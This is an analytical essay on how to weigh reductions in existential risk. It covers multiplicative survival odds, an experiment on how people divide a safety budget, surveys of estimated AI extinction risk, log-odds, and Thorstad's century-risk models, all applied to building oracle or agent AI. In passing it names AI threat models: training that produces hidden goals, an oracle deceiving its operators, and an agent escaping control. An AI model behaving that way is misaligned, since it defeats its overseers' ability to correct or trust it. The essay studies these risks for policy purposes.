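For example, suppose a government has $100 million. People have a 20% chance of surviving risk A, and the whole budget would raise it to 40%. They have a 45% chance of surviving risk B, and the whole budget would raise it to 75%. Dividing each current chance by the gain from the whole budget gives ratios of 0.20/0.20 = 1 for A and 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 for B. The formula assigns $75 million to A and $25 million to B, which raises overall survival from 9% to about 18.4%. Spending everything on B would reduce a single risk the most, by 30 percentage points, but would raise overall survival to only 15%.

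In the paper's own example, people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, so they survive both 1.6% of the time. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and a second would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project adds 5 percentage points and the second adds 40, but the first is better because it raises the chance of surviving both to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while the second raises it to 3.2% (4% × 80%).

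The absolute reduction in risk measures the value of a gain when it is a reduction in the total risk. Equal reductions in individual risks can have very different values. A fall from 99.9% to 99.6% and a fall from 10% to 9.7% are equally valuable if each figure is the total risk in a separate world. But suppose the figures are for two independent risks in the same world. People then start with a 0.09% chance of surviving both. The first fall raises that chance to 0.36%, while the second raises it only to 0.0903%, so the first adds 900 times as much.

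The rule therefore gives a pessimist about AI a reason to spend more on AI safety. Someone who thinks people will probably survive a pandemic but not superhuman AI should, all else equal, prefer reducing the AI risk by one percentage point to reducing the pandemic risk by the same amount. But the rule favors spending more on AI safety only if money can improve the chance of survival, and it may not. In his forum post about the study, Elga cites Appendix D of Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) for the point that the best allocation depends on the starting chances of survival.

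### How people divide it

Elga and his co-authors tested whether people follow the rule by asking volunteers to act as the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each volunteer divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, trying to minimise the chance that any of them happened. The volunteers saw each disaster's probability and how much the full budget would reduce it. The researchers generated 120 such problems from random figures and gave each volunteer six.

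The researchers ran the first experiment online in November 2023 with people in the United States. Of the 1,199 people recruited, 783 finished and passed an attention check. On average, these participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured the spread by entropy, which is 0 if one project gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get equal shares. The best allocations averaged 0.83, while the participants' averaged 1.03.

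The volunteers generally gave more to disasters where money would do more good, as they should have, but they gave too little to the disasters people were least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the volunteers' choices, which gave a weight of 0.97 to the starting chance of survival and 2.39 to addressability. When they fitted the same formula to the best allocations, the weights were 3.63 and 2.98. So the volunteers responded to addressability about four-fifths as strongly as they should have, but to the chance of survival only about a quarter as strongly.

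One possible explanation was that the wording had hidden the relevant ratio. In January 2024 the researchers gave new volunteers the same 120 problems, now worded in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. One group saw that chance with and without the full budget. The other group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance. In the first group, 797 volunteers finished and passed the attention check, and in the second, 492 did. The two experiments had 2,072 participants in all.

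Neither version helped. The average allocations closely resembled those in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. The researchers also checked whether volunteers were adding the chances of survival instead of multiplying them. That would have meant putting all the money on the disaster with the highest addressability, which didn't match what the volunteers did either.

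The study is good evidence that ordinary people have poor intuitions about problems of this kind. It is weaker evidence about how governments or laboratories spend real money, and the researchers recommend repeating it with policymakers. They note that each extra dollar usually buys less safety than the last, which their model ignores. They don't know why participants chose as they did. No participant had to choose between an oracle and an agent, but someone who dismisses a small reduction in risk because they think AI will probably kill everyone anyway could be making a similar mistake.

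The researchers suggest showing decision-makers whole plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare separate projects. For the choice between oracles and agents, decision-makers would compare the total risk if one laboratory switches to an oracle with the total risk if, for example, every laboratory keeps its agents and monitors them better. The first plan might make one system much safer and still leave the world in more danger than the second.

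### When every risk is low

Vasco, a reader of Elga's forum post, objected that the effect is slight in practice because the real risks are low. In the paper's sample problem, the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a 0.0774% chance of surviving them all. He thought the true chance of avoiding near-term extinction was close to 100%. When people will almost certainly survive every other risk, multiplying a gain by the chance of surviving those risks hardly changes it. The gains from different projects then add up, and the money should go wherever it removes the most percentage points of risk per dollar.

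Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero, and said that Ord also notes this in Appendix D. Vasco replied that 10% was low enough. If two independent risks of 10% each fall by 1 point, survival rises from 81% to 82.81%. That is a gain of 1.81 points, slightly less than the 2 points from adding the two reductions.

Elga then worked out how much the starting chances of survival affect the choice between two projects. If people survive one risk with probability s₁ and another with probability s₂, raising s₁ by a small amount x adds x × s₂ to the overall chance of survival, and raising s₂ by x adds x × s₁. The project that raises s₁ is therefore s₂/s₁ times as valuable as the other. If s₁ is 90% and s₂ is 99%, it is worth 10% more. If s₁ were 80%, it would be worth about 24% more. Elga accepted that the difference is modest for risks that people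 have more than a 90% chance of surviving.

The two agreed about the mathematics, so how much the effect matters depends on how dangerous the world is. Counting points per dollar is a decent guide for someone who accepts Hinton's range for AI and puts every other risk at about 1%, though it undervalues work on AI by roughly 10% to 24%. It is a terrible guide for someone who puts the risk from AI at 99.6%, because taking a point off that risk would add almost 250 times as much to overall survival as taking a point off a separate 1% risk.

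Vasco also wondered whether it was worth trying to avoid the catastrophes with only a 0.0774% chance of survival. But if the $100 million budget could double that chance, it would save about 6 million expected lives at roughly $16 each.

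## How estimates of existential risk change the weight of a small reduction

Published estimates of the risk that AI will kill everyone range from below 1% to near certainty. People who agree on how an oracle works can still disagree about its value because they estimate this risk differently.

### The latest estimates

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The group asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

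In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These answers can't be converted into a probability of existential catastrophe, because the question counts disasters that most people would survive and leaves out a future in which AI takes permanent control without killing many people.

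The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, is before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

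Individual researchers differ as widely. Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no time frame. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't agree to slow down. By contrast, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

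### Why these numbers are weak evidence

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction the way they can check a weather forecaster's estimates, by counting how many of 100 days given a 10% chance of rain were wet. Hinton recently called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

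A median doesn't show how much people disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered the general question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

The median doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* also reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave a chance above 10%, depending on how the researchers phrased the question.

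The people who answer may not be typical either. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. Its researchers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts looked for participants. The answers also predate the agent incidents of 2026.

Surveys of people who chose to work on AI risk are more biased. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* says that citing such a survey without a warning is like concluding that most philosophers believe in God because most philosophers of religion do.

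Repetition can make a figure look better supported than it is. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, so their agreement adds little evidence. People also change the claim as they repeat it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, described the survey result to TVW as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", although the question also covered disempowerment.

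These surveys show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not whether the risk is closer to 5% or 50%. None of the questions is about how much lower the risk would be if developers built oracles instead of agents.

### Three ways an oracle could lower the risk

How much the starting estimate matters depends on how an oracle lowers the risk. It might remove one accident that adds 1 percentage point to the total. It might let people stop a tenth of all disasters, whatever their cause, because somebody notices a bad plan before carrying it out. Or it might halve the odds of catastrophe (the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of survival).

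If the starting risk is p, halving these odds lowers it to p/(2 − p). The gain is therefore p(1 − p)/(2 − p). The table shows how many percentage points each kind of improvement removes:

| Starting risk | 1 point removed | A tenth of the risk removed | Odds of catastrophe halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 16.7 |
| 99% | 1 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

Raising the estimate from 10% to Irving's 50% does not change the gain in the first column, but makes it five times as large in the second and about three and a half times as large in the third.

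In the last column, the gain peaks at 17.2 points, when the starting risk is about 59%. When the risk is low, halving the odds nearly halves the risk, but there is little risk to remove. When the risk is very high, halving the odds nearly doubles the chance of survival, but that chance remains tiny. Similarly, an extra day of revision helps students near the pass mark most and does little for those who would pass or fail anyway.

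### Yudkowsky's log-odds

In the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky used this idea to explain why modest improvements may do little for a project that is likely to fail. He described a project's chance of success as an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A project far down the left side therefore needs many improvements before its chance of success rises noticeably.

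The curve becomes a straight line if we measure success by log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Each doubling of the odds of survival adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log-odds, whatever the project's starting odds. If a safety measure adds that fixed amount, the last column of the table shows its effect on the probability.

In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* (April 2022), Yudkowsky proposed measuring efforts to avert an AI catastrophe by how much they raise humanity's log-odds of survival. He thought survival so unlikely that most useful work would barely change its probability, but people could still see progress in the log-odds.

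Log-odds are a reasonable measure of progress on a hard problem, but a poor measure of how much good that progress does. Cutting the risk from 50% to 20% raises the odds of survival by about the same factor as cutting it from 99.9% to 99.6%, but saves 100 times as many lives in expectation. For a given starting risk, however, log-odds and percentage points rank projects in the same order, so a pessimist choosing between two designs can use either.

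There is no general reason to expect an oracle to add a fixed amount to the log-odds. That would be plausible if safety depended on many small improvements and nobody knew how many were needed. But if one hidden flaw will defeat every design, an oracle that doesn't fix it may add almost nothing.

### When a high estimate comes with a small gain

Someone's estimate of the total risk is not enough to read the gain off the table, because the belief that makes the estimate high can also make the gain small. For example, someone who expects hidden goals in any sufficiently capable system will usually give a high total risk and also expect an oracle to be nearly as dangerous as an agent.

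Suppose two people accept the same invented figures. If training usually produces hidden goals, an agent carries a 95% risk and an oracle 90%. If training rarely produces them, an agent carries a 20% risk and an oracle 4%. The two people differ only in how likely they think the first case is:

| Chance that training usually produces hidden goals | Agent's risk | Oracle's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
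| 10% | 27.5% | 12.6% | 14.9 points |
| 90% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 6.1 points |

The pessimist thinks the agent is more than three times as dangerous as the optimist does, but expects less than half the gain from choosing an oracle. The optimist thinks an oracle would remove about 54% of the agent's risk. If it removed the same share of the risk the pessimist estimates, the gain would be 47 percentage points, nearly eight times what the pessimist expects.

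A high estimate can also come with a large gain, if most of the danger is specific to agents. Asking people for the most likely cause only partly shows whether this is the case. When Kauk asked the language models, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI, which covers both an agent that escapes and an oracle that deceives its operators. The same answer from human experts wouldn't reveal the gain either. It would be more useful to ask forecasters to estimate the risk if the leading developers build only oracles, and the risk if they build agents. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks about separate scenarios for slow and rapid progress, so this question would fit its method.

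### Being unsure which world this is

Many people don't have a settled estimate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the world is nearly hopeless, where an oracle would remove only 0.1 percentage points of risk, and that it is middling, where an oracle would remove 10. The expected gain is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.05 points

About 99% of this expected gain comes from the middling world. If the person became 95% confident that the world was nearly hopeless, the expected gain would fall to about 0.6 points, and 84% of it would still come from the middling world. So for this choice, it matters less whether a 99% estimate really means 70%. A pessimist who allows even a small chance of being wrong can have good reason to choose the oracle.

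The gain has to be calculated for each world separately and then averaged. Suppose the risk is 99.9% in one world and 50% in the other, and an oracle halves the odds of catastrophe in both. It removes 0.1 points in the first and 16.7 in the second, an average of 8.4. Averaging the two risks first would give about 75%, and halving the odds from there would give a gain of 15 points. A single figure for the total risk therefore isn't enough to find the gain, even if everyone agrees that an oracle halves the odds.

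The calculation also has to include the alternatives. Suppose a campaign to stop development altogether has a 10% chance of success in either world, and success would remove all the risk. The campaign would reduce the risk by about 10 points in the nearly hopeless world and 5 in the middling one, an average of 7.5. The oracle's average is 5.05. If people could pursue only one of the two projects, the campaign would be the better choice, because it also helps in the world where the oracle is almost useless.

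In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky warned against coping with despair by assuming that the problem is easier than it looks. One such assumption may be harmless, but people who make several can end up planning for a world very unlike the real one. If a plan depends on four independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. The expected-gain calculation avoids this mistake as long as it includes the possibility that the world is nearly hopeless.

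### A danger that returns every century

All these figures assume one dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the danger returns every century, a high risk also means that humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this century.

The philosopher David Thorstad examines this case in *High risk, low reward*, using a model he credits to Ord. The model assumes that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that every century people survive has the same value, v. Surviving this century is then worth v for this century, (1 − r)v for the next, (1 − r)²v for the one after that, and so on, which adds up to v/r. Since the chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the expected value of the future is (1 − r)v/r. That equals the value of four centuries of human life if the risk is 20%, and of 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

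Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr, and surviving is worth v/r, so the project's value is

fr × v/r = fv

The value of halving the risk r doesn't depend on the size of r. Halving a risk of 20% removes ten times as many percentage points as halving a risk of 2%, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long on average, so either reduction adds an average of half a century to humanity's future.

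If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, c, it is worth cv/r. Removing 1 point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. In this model, a pessimist has less reason than an optimist to value the same reduction in points.

Applying the three rules from the earlier table to this model gives the following values, in centuries of human life:

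| Risk in every century | 1 point removed this century | A tenth of the risk removed | Odds of catastrophe halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the value now falls from top to bottom instead of peaking, because the future gets shorter as the risk rises. Halving the odds still removes the most percentage points when the risk is near the middle.

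Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the next century is worth v, the one after it 2v, and so on, cutting the next century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If every century is worth v and a project cuts the risk by a tenth in all of them, the project is worth about 0.56v. An oracle that everyone adopted permanently could lower the risk in every future century like this, but the value would still be modest while the remaining risk stayed high.

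### What Thorstad's result rules out

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, if Earth could support a billion people for a billion years. Thorstad replies that this reduction applies to the total risk over those billion years. A reduction that size would leave humanity at least a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, which requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times higher.

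The same paper shows that reducing one risk is worth less when other risks are high. According to one published estimate, a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% could save a year of human life for as little as 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds other existential risks, bringing the total to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme works only in the present century, it rises to $250. The value of an oracle that removed a small part of the risk from AI would likewise depend on the other risks and on how long its effect lasted.

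Small reductions still have value. In the simple model, cutting a 20% risk to 19% is worth a twentieth as much as a century of all human life, and much of that benefit goes to people alive today. Thorstad accepts that existing projects to reduce the risk might be valuable, perhaps even for their effects on the present generation alone.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use an economic model to study what a planner acting for humanity would give up to avoid an AI catastrophe. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk couldn't be reduced to zero. This second finding depends on a limit to how much people can benefit from greater wealth. Without that limit, enormous economic growth could justify taking the risk, although the planner would still pay a lot to lower it.

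### Whether the danger will pass

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may be high now but fall sharply once people learn to manage new technologies. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops to a much lower level. In his model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

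fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V_safe

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period. The second is the benefit of being more likely to reach safety, where V_safe is the value of the future from then on.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. If the 20% risk lasts 20 centuries, the value falls to about 0.4 centuries, because people will probably die out before the risk falls. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, the value is about 1.6 centuries.

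Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and may as well enjoy the time they have.

How long the danger lasts also determines whether a higher risk estimate makes a fixed proportional cut more valuable. If the future after the danger is very long, the second part of the formula matters most, and it is largest when r = 1/N. The value of the cut therefore keeps rising with the risk if the danger lasts one century, but if it lasts five, the value peaks at a risk of 20% per century and then falls.

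Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how. If all countries acted as one, for example, they would care more about dangers that threaten everybody. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting would give them at most 20 times as much reason to act, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

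Thorstad also considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies should spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that in this model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the risk from AI comes from advancing technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, although each country would prefer the others to pay. He sees little reason to think a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence, though settling other planets would protect people from asteroids.

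These objections weaken the case for a short dangerous period, but they don't show that one is very unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to the simple model and a 10% chance to the version where the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries of human life, and nearly 95% of that value comes from the version they think is probably false. As with the nearly hopeless and middling worlds, most of the value can come from a less likely possibility.

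Thorstad also sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger, for example if a single AI-controlled authority prevented every other catastrophe. If the danger ends that way, the safer design for this century may not be the one that brings lasting safety. An oracle could help people work out how to protect themselves, but they would have to carry out its advice century after century. An agent with the right goals could do more of that work itself, but one with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe.
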